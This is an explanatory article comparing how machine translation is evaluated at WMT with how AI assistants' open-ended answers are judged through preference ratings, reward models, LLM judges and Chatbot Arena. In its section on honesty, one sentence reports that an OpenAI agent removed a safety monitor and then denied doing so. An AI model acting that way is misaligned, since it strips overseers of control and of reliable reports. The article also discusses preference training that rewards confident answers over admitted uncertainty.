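# What machine translation evaluation teaches about judging the open-ended answers of AI assistants

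## How translations are judged and how assistants' answers are judged

Machine translation evaluation is the study of how to tell whether a computer's translation is good and whether one translation system is better than another. Researchers have worked on it for more than twenty years. For most of that time they have also studied the evaluation methods themselves, including which raters notice errors and which automatic scores agree with careful human readers. Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now face a similar problem, because their systems write free text in reply to almost any request and someone has to decide which replies are better. How much these developers can borrow from translation research depends on how similar the two tasks are, so this section follows one example of each from start to finish.

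### One sentence, three translations

Take the German sentence "Der Arzt hat ihr von der Reise abgeraten." This is the **source**, the text to translate. A professional translator renders it as "The doctor advised her not to make the trip." When evaluators use such a translation as a model for judging others, they call it the **reference**. Three computer programs then translate the same sentence:

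- System A: "The doctor advised her against the trip."
- System B: "The doctor advised her to make the trip."
- System C: "Doctor has advised to her against trip."

A **system** is anything that translates, from a university's small research model to a commercial chatbot. A **segment** is the unit that a rater scores, either a sentence or a paragraph, depending on the test.

A rater who knows both languages will find no fault with translation A. Translation B is good English but means the opposite of the German, while translation C keeps the meaning in clumsy English. Evaluators therefore separate **adequacy** (or accuracy), whether a translation keeps the meaning of the source, from **fluency**, whether it reads naturally. A rater who reads only the English can see that B is fluent but can't tell that it is inadequate.

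The simplest way for the rater to record a judgment is to give each translation a number from 0 to 100, say 95 for A, 10 for B and 55 for C. More elaborate protocols, MQM and ESA, have the rater mark individual errors as well. Judging single outputs like this is called segment-level evaluation. Averaging a system's scores over hundreds of segments gives a system-level judgment. A scoring method can do well at the system level and badly at the segment level, because many small scoring mistakes cancel out in an average.

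Human ratings cost money and take weeks, so researchers also use a **metric**, an automatic method that scores outputs. The oldest metrics, of which BLEU is the best known, count the words and word sequences that a translation shares with the reference. In this example, such a metric scores B highest, although B is the only translation that could send a patient on the wrong journey. All eight words of B occur in the reference in the same order, and only "not" is missing, while six of A's seven words occur in the reference.

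One sentence proves little about whether a metric can be trusted in general. To find out, researchers carry out a **meta-evaluation**, a test of the evaluation method itself. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements: system outputs, human judgments of those outputs, and automatic scores for the same outputs. Researchers can then calculate how closely the automatic scores agree with the human judgments.

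### The yearly WMT cycle

Most of this material comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006. It centres on shared tasks, in which many teams work on the same unseen data. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes one full round.

The organisers first collect recent texts, so that they are unlikely to be in the systems' training data. The 2025 texts included news articles from February of that year, threads from the social network Mastodon, short YouTube clips and a story by an amateur writer. The organisers accept only texts originally written in the source language, because translated text has peculiarities that can distort the results. Human translators then write reference translations. The teams receive the sources and send back their systems' translations, and the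 organisers add the output of chatbots and online translation services. In 2025 there were 60 systems, 36 from participants and 24 added by the organisers. Professional annotators rated the output for half of the 30 language pairs, in segments of roughly 100 words. Afterwards the organisers publish the submissions, sources, references and human judgments online.

A second competition, for metrics, builds on the first. Its participants receive the sources and the translations and must predict a quality score for every segment. In the call for the 2026 round, WMT26 (2026) set a deadline of 2 August and expected the human judgments to be complete only around September, so nobody could tune a metric to them. The organisers planned to rank the metrics by how well they correlated with the human scores at both the segment and the system level.

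The ratings stay available, and the same call links to human judgments from almost every year since 2008, although the protocol changed several times. A researcher with a new metric can run it on translations from 2017 and see the same day how well it would have done. Kreutzer and colleagues credit this practice of releasing outputs with prompting much of the research on metrics.

Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who works on text generation, suggests in *MQM shows the power of a gold-standard evaluation* (2024) that a medical community might agree on five-year mortality as its standard and then look for quicker measures that predict it. Similarly, once translation researchers had accepted one careful protocol for human evaluation, they could test cheaper protocols and automatic judges against it. By Reiter's definition, a gold standard should also predict usefulness in the real world, but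 Reiter mainly documents that the field has come to agree on one.

The 2025 round shows why automatic rankings need a human check. Before the human ratings were in, the organisers sent participants a ranking by automatic metrics. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), they warned that it might favour systems that produce several candidate translations and use a quality score to choose among them. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that ranking for all but one language pair, but the human raters placed it considerably below the best systems. The organisers of WMT26 (2026) decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

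### One question, two answers

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Why are the leaves on my tomato plants turning yellow?" A language model picks its words partly at random, so the developer can get two different answers by asking it the same question twice.

The first answer lists overwatering, a lack of nitrogen and disease as common causes of yellowing leaves, states that the description is not enough to choose between them, and asks whether the yellowing began on the lower leaves. The second answer attributes the yellowing to a lack of nitrogen and recommends a fertiliser, with a dose and a weekly schedule.

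A rater reads both answers and picks the better one. That choice is the **human preference**, and it is all the developer records in the basic procedure. Suppose this rater picks the second answer because it offers a plan.

The developer collects a very large number of such choices and uses them to train a **reward model**, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. In the usual method, the chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their rewards, r₁ and r₂:

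P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal rewards, raters are predicted to pick either one with equal probability. If one answer leads by one point, they are predicted to pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself, whereas a translation score of 90 out of 100 is at least meant to have one.

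The next step has no counterpart in the example of the German sentence. The assistant answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the assistant from changing too much. Some leave out the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs. Both methods produce a **preference-trained assistant**. If raters generally prefer a confident plan to a question in return, the assistant will learn to write confident plans. For much of mathematics and programming, developers can instead use a program that checks the answer, but no such program exists for the question about the tomato plants.

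Human judges are slow and expensive for assistants' answers too, so developers often use an **LLM judge**, a large language model prompted to score or compare outputs. Kreutzer and colleagues link the spread of these judges to the newness of open-ended chat, which lacked the decades of metrics research that translation had. Tools for translation and tools for assistants have since begun to merge. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) prompt a language model to pick the better of two candidate translations for their system. They tell it to ignore the candidates' labels (A or B), order and length, presumably because these can sway its choice.

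Finally, assistants are judged on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known one, a visitor puts a question to two models, compares the replies and votes for a winner or a tie, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Its maintainers occasionally release part of the data, and according to Kreutzer and colleagues these releases form the largest public collection of human preferences across languages. They are assistants' closest equivalent to the WMT archive, but WMT has every system translate the same texts, while Arena visitors bring their own questions and their own standards for a good answer.

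### What "helpful" and "honest" mean

The rater who chose the fertiliser plan did not have to give a reason. Developers want such choices to reflect real qualities of the answer, above all helpfulness and honesty, and some have written down what they mean by these. OpenAI did so in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), gave the goal as models that are useful, safe and in line with the needs of users and developers. A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

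The value on that list closest to helpfulness is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach. In a statement that appears in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI explains it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a longer passage in which OpenAI counts it as a failure when a model follows instructions only literally or "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI also warns against the opposite fault, in which a model privately decides what a person really wants. It says the model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think again.

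This is awkward for anyone who trains assistants on quick preferences, since a quick preference more or less records immediate approval. A rater with time and some knowledge of plants may well look beyond their first impression, but the procedure does not guarantee it.

Newsroom America summarises honesty in the new text as the model being truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. The word "does" matters because a model can also misreport its own actions. Constantin reports that, a week before the new Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A reader who had only the denial could not have told that it was false.

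As a working definition, an answer is **helpful** to the extent that it brings people closer to their goals, including those they would have if they knew the relevant facts. It is **honest** to the extent that it gives a true picture of what the model knows, what it has done and how sure it is. An accurate answer may not be honest. If the tomato plants do lack nitrogen, the second answer is correct, but it is still not honest if the model had no grounds for choosing that cause over the others and hid that.

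These definitions don't give raters a rubric, a list of criteria to tick off. Mowshowitz observes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. A rater using the Spec would still have to decide how to weigh a definite plan against an admission of doubt.

### The two procedures side by side

| | Translation | Assistant |
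|---|---|---|
| What the rater sees | A source and one or more translations | A question and two answers |
| Who rates | At WMT, mostly professional annotators | Paid raters, website visitors or another model |
| What the rater records | Usually a score from 0 to 100, often with marked errors | Usually which answer is better |
| Automatic substitute | Metric | Reward model or LLM judge |
| Test of the substitute | Every year, on public human ratings | Less regular, with less public data |
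| Main use of the judgments | Ranking systems and testing metrics | Ranking systems and training them |

The rows don't show a difference in what the rater can check. Whoever rates translation B can compare it with the German and find the lost negation without knowing anything about medicine or the patient. An answer about tomatoes has no source text that fixes its content, so the rater has to know the subject or look it up. Even an omission is hard to judge, because an answer that leaves out a rare disease may just be sensibly short, whereas dropping a sentence from a translation is normally an error. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since an assistant that summarises a document does have a source. Translations can also come with instructions. WMT26 attached some to its texts, for instance on formality or glossary use, and announced that it would treat a failure to follow them as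 a translation error.

Good answers also vary more than good translations. Two good translations of the doctor's sentence will differ by a few words, while two good answers to the gardener may not share a single sentence, and which is better can depend on whether the gardener is a beginner. A single reference answer therefore represents a much smaller share of the good answers than a reference translation does of the good translations, and two raters can disagree without either being wrong. The closest parallel is literary translation, where Reiter points to work in which counting errors failed because good translators add and omit things on purpose.

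The two fields also use their judgments differently. Mistakes by WMT's raters produce a faulty ranking, which other researchers can correct from the published data. Preference raters' judgments are used to train the assistant, so training builds in any weakness the raters share, and similar raters will then judge the assistant to have improved. The warning about translation systems that choose among candidates by quality score concerns a milder form of this problem, whereas assistants are normally trained on raters' preferences.

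Kreutzer and colleagues nevertheless argue that evaluation of multilingual language models should borrow from machine translation evaluation. They say that evaluations of the text these models generate lack rigour, consistency and, above all, meta-evaluation. Most of the test sets in their survey have fewer than 500 prompts per language, whereas translation test sets have more than 1,000. They recommend practices that translation researchers already follow, such as testing whether a difference between two systems could be due to chance, examining errors as well as averages, and publishing prompts and outputs. They also want the field to find out which differences between models matter to people, adapt its automatic scores to those differences, and repeat the process once the models have improved. Tom Kocmi, one of the five authors, also leads WMT's general translation task, so he knows the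 methods first-hand but is hardly neutral about their value.

The paper acknowledges that open-ended tasks are more ambiguous than translation, whose criteria are better defined with respect to a reference, and so "not all approaches for MT evaluation might transfer equally well". It predicts that the gap will shrink as evaluations move towards tightly defined expert tasks like coding and mathematics. That may be right about those tasks, but it doesn't help in the gardener's case. The ambiguity also affects some of the paper's proposals more than others. A sample of 50 questions is too small for a close comparison whether or not a reference exists, and publishing a judge's prompt is as useful for chat as for translation. Decisions about what to ask raters and what to count as an error are much harder to carry over, because in translation the source text mostly settles them.

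## From individual judgments to a ranking of systems

Anyone planning a human evaluation has to decide whether raters will judge each output by itself or against others. In an **absolute judgment**, the rater places one output on a fixed scale, as when translation C got 55 out of 100. In a **comparative judgment**, the rater puts several outputs in order or picks the better of two, as with the two answers about tomato plants.

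Raters can more easily be consistent when comparing translations than when scoring them. A strict rater might give translations C and B scores of 55 and 10, while a lenient one gives them 80 and 40, but both think C is better. Their agreement doesn't show whether C is good. Most raters would choose "Doctor has advised to her against trip" over a translation that reverses the doctor's advice, but a clinic wouldn't want to send either. Absolute scores can show whether a translation is good, provided that raters mean roughly the same thing by 55 and still mean it a week later. WMT's organisers have changed which method they use more than once.

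### From two scales to marked errors

In 2006 and 2007, WMT's raters scored each translated sentence from 1 to 5 for adequacy and separately for fluency. Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues, who ran the 2007 evaluation, found these scores hard to interpret. The guidelines did not specify how much lost meaning separated a 3 from a 4, so raters made up their own rules. The two scores were also so closely correlated that raters may not have been judging the two qualities separately. Raters agreed with each other more often when they ordered several translations of the same sentence from best to worst, and this method, **relative ranking**, became WMT's standard for most of the following decade.

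Ranking produces a lot of data per screen, since ordering five translations gives ten pairwise comparisons. But the number of system pairs to compare grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 190 for twenty. Rankings are also only relative, so they can't show whether this year's winner is better than last year's.

Researchers still use ranking when their question is comparative, though rankings are noisy too. In *Discourse Dependency* (2026), four professional translators ranked four translations of the same text between English and Korean, with ties allowed. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.37. Tau is 1 when two raters order everything the same way and −1 when their orders are opposite, so 0.37 means they agreed on roughly two out of three pairs, ignoring ties. These were the documents on which the translations differed most, which should have made the task easier.

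In 2017 WMT replaced ranking with **Direct Assessment** (DA), developed by Yvette Graham and colleagues. The rater scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100. To correct for differences in strictness, the organisers subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores and divide by the rater's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. An 80 from someone who averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20 becomes +1, and so does a 90 from someone who averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10. The correction works only if raters see a similar mix of translations, because a rater who happens to get the good ones will look lenient.

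DA scores are easy to average, but a score of 70 doesn't show what the rater noticed, and two raters can give it for different reasons. The organisers therefore moved towards having raters mark errors as well as give scores. By 2025 most of WMT's human evaluation used **Error Span Annotation** (ESA), in which the rater marks stretches of text as minor or major errors and then gives a score from 0 to 100.

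### Several translations on one screen

ESA raters, like DA raters, saw one translation at a time. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested showing raters several translations of a document side by side. In this method, called contrastive ESA or cESA, the rater marks the errors in each translation and gives each its own score, in steps of five. Written descriptions anchor the scale. A score of 65 to 80 means that a translation needs light proofreading, and 45 to 60 means that it is usable only after substantial revision. Raters can compare translations as they work, but they record an absolute judgment of each one.

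The main experiment used 97 segments from 38 English documents in the WMT25 data, which were news, short videos and social media posts. Each segment had ten Japanese translations, nine by machines and one by a professional. The researchers added two duplicates to see whether raters would give the same text the same score twice. Professional translators rated all twelve, with one, two, three or four shown on the screen at a time. Each rater saw a given document in only one of these layouts, and a second set of raters repeated the ratings. Disagreement in the table is the average gap between two scores for the same translation, in points out of 100.

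| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Disagreement between raters | Raters' disagreement with themselves | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations per screen. This cut the time per segment by 31%, presumably in large part because raters read the source once for all three, and brought different raters' scores three points closer together. Nearly all of the time saving came from adding the second translation. Raters were no more consistent with themselves, though the margins of error are too wide to distinguish 9.7 from 10.5.

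Part of cESA's advantage over the older protocol comes from its instructions, tutorial and scale rather than from comparison. In a smaller trial, the researchers changed only these three things and still showed one translation per screen. Disagreement between raters fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, while the time per segment rose from 151 to 167 seconds.

Showing raters several translations at once may also have drawbacks. The researchers expected that spotting an error in one translation would help raters find similar errors in the others, but raters marked fewer errors per segment when they saw several translations. They may have stopped flagging minor errors, or they may have read less closely. Scores also rose. All ten translators averaged 5 to 11 points more with two translations per screen than with one, and the weakest system, Laniqo, went from 58.0 to 68.7. Scores from evaluations that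 used different layouts are therefore not comparable.

The researchers also checked whether the other translations on the screen affect a translation's score. A translation lost about half a point on average when it appeared beside stronger ones, while its position on the screen made very little difference. They call the penalty negligible because it is smaller than the differences between systems and because they chose each screen's translations at random. That is true for most of the table but not for the top two systems, which were never more than 0.8 points apart.

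### WMT26: the contrastive method at scale

The WMT26 organisers announced two large changes to their human evaluation. Raters would compare translations, and they would judge every submitted system except broken ones. Previously, automatic scores had helped decide which systems raters saw. To keep the evaluation affordable, the organisers planned to sample weaker systems "less and less" as results came in.

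Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, worked out how such sampling can work. Three of them, Vilém Zouhar, Tom Kocmi and Ondřej Bojar, also helped organise WMT26. They treat the task like that of a gambler looking for the best slot machine with a limited number of coins. Raters first score every system on a few texts. A simple rule then picks the next system to rate, with a probability proportional to one divided by its current rank. With four systems, the leader gets 48% of the new ratings and the others get 24%, 16% and 12%. Zouhar and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal if mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most and all systems' scores vary equally. In practice, some systems' scores vary more than others, so they also propose a method that puts each new rating where it will most increase confidence in the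 order.

With uneven sampling, systems are no longer scored on the same texts. Suppose system X scores 60 on a hard paragraph and 80 on an easy one, while system Y is scored only on the hard one and gets 65. X has the higher plain average, 70 to 65, although Y did better on the only paragraph they share. The paper's remedy is to assume that a score is the sum of the system's quality, the text's difficulty and random noise, and to use this model to fill in the missing scores. Y's predicted score on the easy paragraph is 85, which raises its average to 75 and puts it ahead of X.

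The organisers presented their findings in "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recomputed results from the released ratings. They count 102,060 rated items, 561,481 marked errors and 48 systems. They had also entered a set of machine translations under the name PseudoRef.

The ranking of systems depended on how the ratings on this scale were averaged. Raters scored each spoken document as a single segment, whereas a software document could contribute up to 37 segments. Averaged over segments, PseudoRef scored 75.8 and came thirteenth of the 44 systems in the language pairs it covered. When Kanojia and colleagues averaged within each document first, it scored 67.4 and came twentieth, because it did poorly on spoken documents, which now made up two thirds of the total. Machine translations that people had corrected rose from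 eighth to second. Translations people wrote from scratch came first under both methods, though they existed for only six of the sixteen language pairs.

Chance alone would have changed PseudoRef's rank much less. When the team repeatedly redrew the segments at random, the rank stayed between eleventh and fifteenth in 95% of the draws. The released data do not show which average the official ranking uses. Neither average is wrong, but a company that subtitles videos should care more about the average over documents than a company that translates software menus should.

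### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena has only votes, with no scores to average, and a model's share of wins depends on which opponents it happened to meet. The standard remedy is the **Bradley-Terry model**, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every system a positive strength, s, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

This is the reward model's formula in another form, with a system's strength in place of e raised to the power of an answer's reward.

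Suppose A wins 60 of 90 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 90 against C. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these votes exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) both equal two thirds. The model then predicts that A would win 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of votes against C, although nobody has compared them. If a fourth system, D, has been compared only with C and also won 60 of 90 votes, it has the same share of wins as A. But its strength is 2, the same as B's, because its opponent was weaker than A's.

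The prediction for A and C can be wrong. If A is better at programming and C at writing letters, and the people who compare them mostly want letters, C may win. No single list of strengths can then fit all the votes. Zouhar and colleagues also regard such fitted strengths as harder to interpret than a cESA average, which is the mean of the scores people gave.

Strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would fit the example just as well as 4, 2 and 1, because only the ratios matter. One answer can beat another whether both are excellent or both are dangerous. If every model on a leaderboard gave worse answers but voters' preferences between them stayed the same, the ranking would not change.

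### Ties

The basic formula doesn't account for ties, which are common. According to Kreutzer and colleagues, they made up between 27 and 43% of Chatbot Arena battles in 2024 data, depending on the language. Analysts have to choose how to treat them, and the choice can change the result. If A wins 36 votes, B wins 24 and 40 are ties, A's share is 60% without the ties and 56% if a tie counts as half a win for each side.

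A tie is also ambiguous, because the visitor may have found both answers excellent or both useless, or may not have read them closely. Arena has offered a separate button for "both are bad", which gives a little information about absolute quality as long as analysts don't merge those votes with other ties. Ties complicate the testing of automatic metrics too.

How often raters see a difference between translations depends partly on what they are asked. For *FiRE* (2026), three raters per language direction compared translations from six systems, on particular criteria and overall. They gave a clear verdict most often on overall quality, possibly because an overall judgment covers every aspect of a translation and some difference usually decides it. This makes the overall question efficient for ranking systems, but the differences it detects may not be important, since a rater who has to choose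 between two nearly equal texts may decide based on a comma.

### Which differences are real

Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called Algharb were the top two systems in all four layouts of the cESA experiment. Gemini was ahead by 0.3 points with one translation per screen, 0.6 with three and 0.1 with four, while Algharb was ahead by 0.8 with two. One of them has to come first in a league table, but these results give little reason to prefer either.

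WMT's organisers have long handled such cases with **significance clusters**. For each pair of systems, they test whether a gap as large as the observed one would be unlikely if the two were equally good. They then group the systems so that every system in a higher cluster is significantly better than every system in a lower one. The order within a cluster means little. Clusters can be wide, because three systems share one if the test separates neither A from B nor B from C, even when A is significantly better than C.

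With twenty equally good systems there are 190 pairs to test, and at the usual 5% threshold nine or ten of them will look different by luck. To allow for this, WMT has used the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each test. The result can also depend on whether the test compares segments or whole documents. Excluding speech, Kanojia and colleagues found that PseudoRef trailed the corrected machine translations by 2.2 points over 1,161 segments, a statistically significant gap. Over the 178 documents that contained those segments, the gap was 1.0 points and could have been due to chance. Segments from one document share a topic and a style, so they are not fully independent evidence.

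**Statistical power** is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Suppose people who have a preference choose A over B 55% of the time. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting this needs about 780 votes that aren't ties, or about 1,070 to 1,370 votes in total at the tie rates on Chatbot Arena. If people choose A 60% of the time, about 200 votes that aren't ties are enough. Kreutzer and colleagues note that in translation, about 1,500 source texts are usually enough to rank even close systems.

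They show what happens with less data by comparing two small language models, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on 500 prompts in each of 23 languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. In Hebrew, a few prompts were enough to establish that Aya won more often. In Chinese, even 300 were not enough to separate the two. The models may still differ in Chinese, but a test of that size could not detect it. With very large samples, by contrast, a difference can be statistically significant and still too small for any user to notice.

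### Easy tests

More ratings are of limited use if the test is too easy. When every system translates a sentence correctly, the scores differ only because of noise in the ratings. Kocmi and colleagues subtitled their report on WMT25 "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". For that round, the organisers developed a way to sample difficult texts and chose more complex sources.

Easy tests have misled the field before. Kreutzer and colleagues recall that some test sets contained source texts that were themselves translations from the target language. Such texts are easier to translate back, and they contributed to false claims that machines had matched human translators. Translated prompts can also distort comparisons of assistants. When the team replaced original prompts with machine-translated versions, Aya Expanse 8B's average lead over Gemma2 9B grew from 0.18 to 0.32 on a scale where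 1 would mean winning every comparison, probably because Aya coped better with badly translated questions.

Some raters found little to criticise even in translations of the harder WMT25 texts. Kanojia and colleagues took the highest-rated translation of each paragraph and found that these averaged 98.9 out of 100 for English to Chinese, but only 83.4 for English to Icelandic. Picking the top score from many noisy ones inflates these averages, so they don't show that the typical system scored near the maximum. Including video or screenshots can also make the test harder. In the WMT26 data, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on documents with them and 88.6 on plain text.

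The average score on a hard test, whose texts are chosen because systems fail on them, is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user will meet a failure. An evaluator who wants both a ranking and an estimate of everyday quality also needs a random sample of texts.

### Which format suits assistants

Pairwise voting has advantages besides convenience. It doesn't require an agreed scale for the quality of an answer about tomato plants, and no such scale exists. The visitor who asked the question knows what they wanted, while a hired rater has to guess. Comparison can also expose omissions, as when a gardener reads in one answer that disease can turn leaves yellow and notices that the other never mentions it. Finally, the questions are ones that people chose to ask, whereas the organisers of a fixed test have to guess what people would ask.

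Still, Zouhar and colleagues attribute the dominance of comparison outside translation to a lack of protocols for absolute scores, and that is a weaker reason to use comparison than evidence that it works better. A developer deciding whether to release an assistant needs to know whether its answers are good enough, which a win rate against last year's model can't show. Votes on different questions also can't be used for the paired comparisons that let translation researchers learn more from each rating. In addition, developers can tune models to win votes.

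A format like cESA seems a reasonable addition. Raters would see two or three answers to the same question and score each against written descriptions, and the ranking would follow from the scores. The descriptions would have to change, since how much proofreading an answer needs doesn't matter to the gardener. One level might be for answers the gardener could safely act on as they stand, and a lower one for answers they would have to check first. The time saving might be smaller than in translation, because a question is usually much shorter than its answers and raters save little by reading it only once. But a rater who has looked up the signs of nitrogen deficiency can use that knowledge to judge every answer on the screen. Where even this is too expensive, evaluators could keep the simple vote and also ask whether the winner was good enough to use.

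## Which raters can see the errors

A good scale and a large sample help little if the raters overlook the mistakes. Anyone who knows German will catch the missing "not" in translation B, but strong systems now rarely make errors that obvious. Their usual errors, such as translating a name in two different ways, are easier to miss. Translation researchers often conclude that evaluators need expert raters. But "expert" can mean at least four things, and a rater can be an expert in any one of these senses without the others.

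Finding errors takes skill in the task, knowledge of the subject, training in the protocol, and time. Professional translators have skill in the task from years of weighing one wording against another. A cardiologist who reads a letter about heart medication knows the subject but may never have translated a line. Training in the protocol teaches raters, for example, how the instructions distinguish a minor error from a major one. A translator with twenty years of experience who gets 30 seconds for a paragraph may miss what a careful student would find in five minutes. An evaluator needs to know which of the four is lacking, because hiring people with better degrees would be a waste if they got the same 30 seconds.

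### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In March 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the machine's translations and for human ones. Under this definition, parity is easier to reach with unobservant raters, because raters who can't tell two translations apart will score them alike.

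The raters were bilingual crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Using Direct Assessment, they scored how accurately each English translation conveyed the meaning of a single Chinese sentence, shown without context. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5. The workers did notice large differences, since they gave Google Translate only 54.1. Hassan and colleagues planted damaged translations to catch inattentive workers, collected at least 1,827 scores per system, repeated the evaluation on other parts of the test set and released their data. They also warned that Microsoft's result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

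Two groups of researchers soon re-examined the claim, using Microsoft's own translations. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) showed professional translators the human and machine translations side by side. Four of the translators also saw the Chinese and chose the version that expressed its meaning better. When they judged single sentences in random order, they chose the human version in 86 of the 189 judgments that weren't ties, a result that could easily be due to chance. When they judged whole news articles, they chose it in 104 of 178, a modest but statistically significant majority.

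Professional translators also saw no difference in accuracy when they judged isolated sentences. Their verdict changed when they saw more of the text at once. One article was about a phone app whose name the human translator always rendered as "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences. A rater who sees these sentences separately can't notice that the name keeps changing.

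Four other translators, all native speakers of English, saw only the English and chose the version that read better. They preferred the human translation on single sentences (106 of 172) and more strongly on whole articles (99 of 143). This surprised the researchers, who had expected fluency to be the machine's strong point. They suggest that machine translations, which tend to be literal, may appeal to raters who are native speakers of the source language.

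Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, examined translation skill more directly. Two professional translators and three language technology researchers ranked a human translation and machine translations from Microsoft and Google, sentence by sentence, while seeing the neighbouring source sentences. The team compared the two groups only on articles originally written in Chinese, because source texts that are themselves translations favour machines, and converted the rankings into scores on a common scale. Among the professionals, the human translation scored 1.05 points higher than Microsoft's, a statistically significant gap. Among the researchers, the gap was 0.38 points and not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more often than the researchers did. The groups were small, however, and also differed in native language. All three researchers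 were native speakers of Chinese, while one of the two professionals was a native speaker of English.

Both re-examinations also have a circularity problem. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk openly assumed that human translation was still better and asked which protocol would show it. On that assumption, any rater who finds parity must have missed something. Pointing to errors that other people can check avoids this problem, and members of both teams did so in a joint paper, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). A bilingual co-author looked for errors in machine and professional translations of 150 sentences without knowing who or what had produced them. The machine translation had at least one error in 118 sentences, and the professional translation in 81. The machine translation had a wrong word in 85 sentences,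 against 51 for the professional one, and wrong word order in 17, against one.

The team had also ordered a second professional translation, which its supplier edited heavily to make it read well. This translation had errors in 103 sentences and left out some of the meaning in 62, compared with 34 in the machine's version. Professional translators did not rate it as significantly more accurate than the machine's. Whether the machine reaches parity with humans therefore depends on which human translation it is compared with.

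The joint paper recommended, among other things, that evaluators use professional translators as raters, whole documents, and texts originally written in the source language. WMT had meanwhile adopted document context and original texts for its 2019 round, but kept its crowd workers and researchers as raters. These two changes were enough to reverse one result. An English–Czech system had outscored the human translation in 2018, but the human translation scored significantly higher than the same system in 2019.

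Professional translators and other raters sometimes reach the same verdict. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) retested three claims from WMT 2019 with translators and with non-translators who knew both languages well. For English to Russian, both groups preferred the human translation, contrary to the claim of parity. For English to German, neither group had a significant preference, so parity held, although WMT had rated the machine higher. The groups disagreed only on German to English, where the two translators preferred one of the human translations to the machine's by 46% to 34% and 57% to 35%. The only non-translator preferred the machine's by 66% to 19%, but that may just be one person's taste.

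### Crowd workers and professionals on the same translations

Each parity study used only a few raters. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared groups of raters on a much larger scale. It used 1,418 English segments translated into German and 2,000 Chinese segments translated into English, all from WMT 2020. Each segment had ten translations. People wrote three of the ten German translations and two of the ten English ones.

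WMT had already collected scores from 0 to 100 for most of these translations. Researchers and translators had scored the German ones, and crowd workers had scored the English ones by comparing them with a reference translation instead of the Chinese source. Freitag and colleagues then hired crowd workers to score every translation from 0 to 6, and six professional translators per language pair to do the same. Six other professionals per language pair used MQM, in which raters mark each error with a category and severity, and a formula converts the marks into a score.

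Freitag and colleagues treat the MQM ranking as the standard. The published ranks show how many of the 45 pairs of systems each group ordered the same way as the MQM raters. WMT had not rated one of the human translations into English, so that direction has only 36 pairs.

| Ratings | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT, 0 to 100 | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
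| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45, with one tie |

For Chinese to English, WMT's ranking agreed with that of the expert MQM raters on exactly half the pairs, the rate expected by chance. WMT's ranking put the human translation last, while the MQM raters put both human translations first. For English to German, WMT's raters ranked the three human translations first, fourth and tenth out of ten, while the MQM raters ranked them in the top three.

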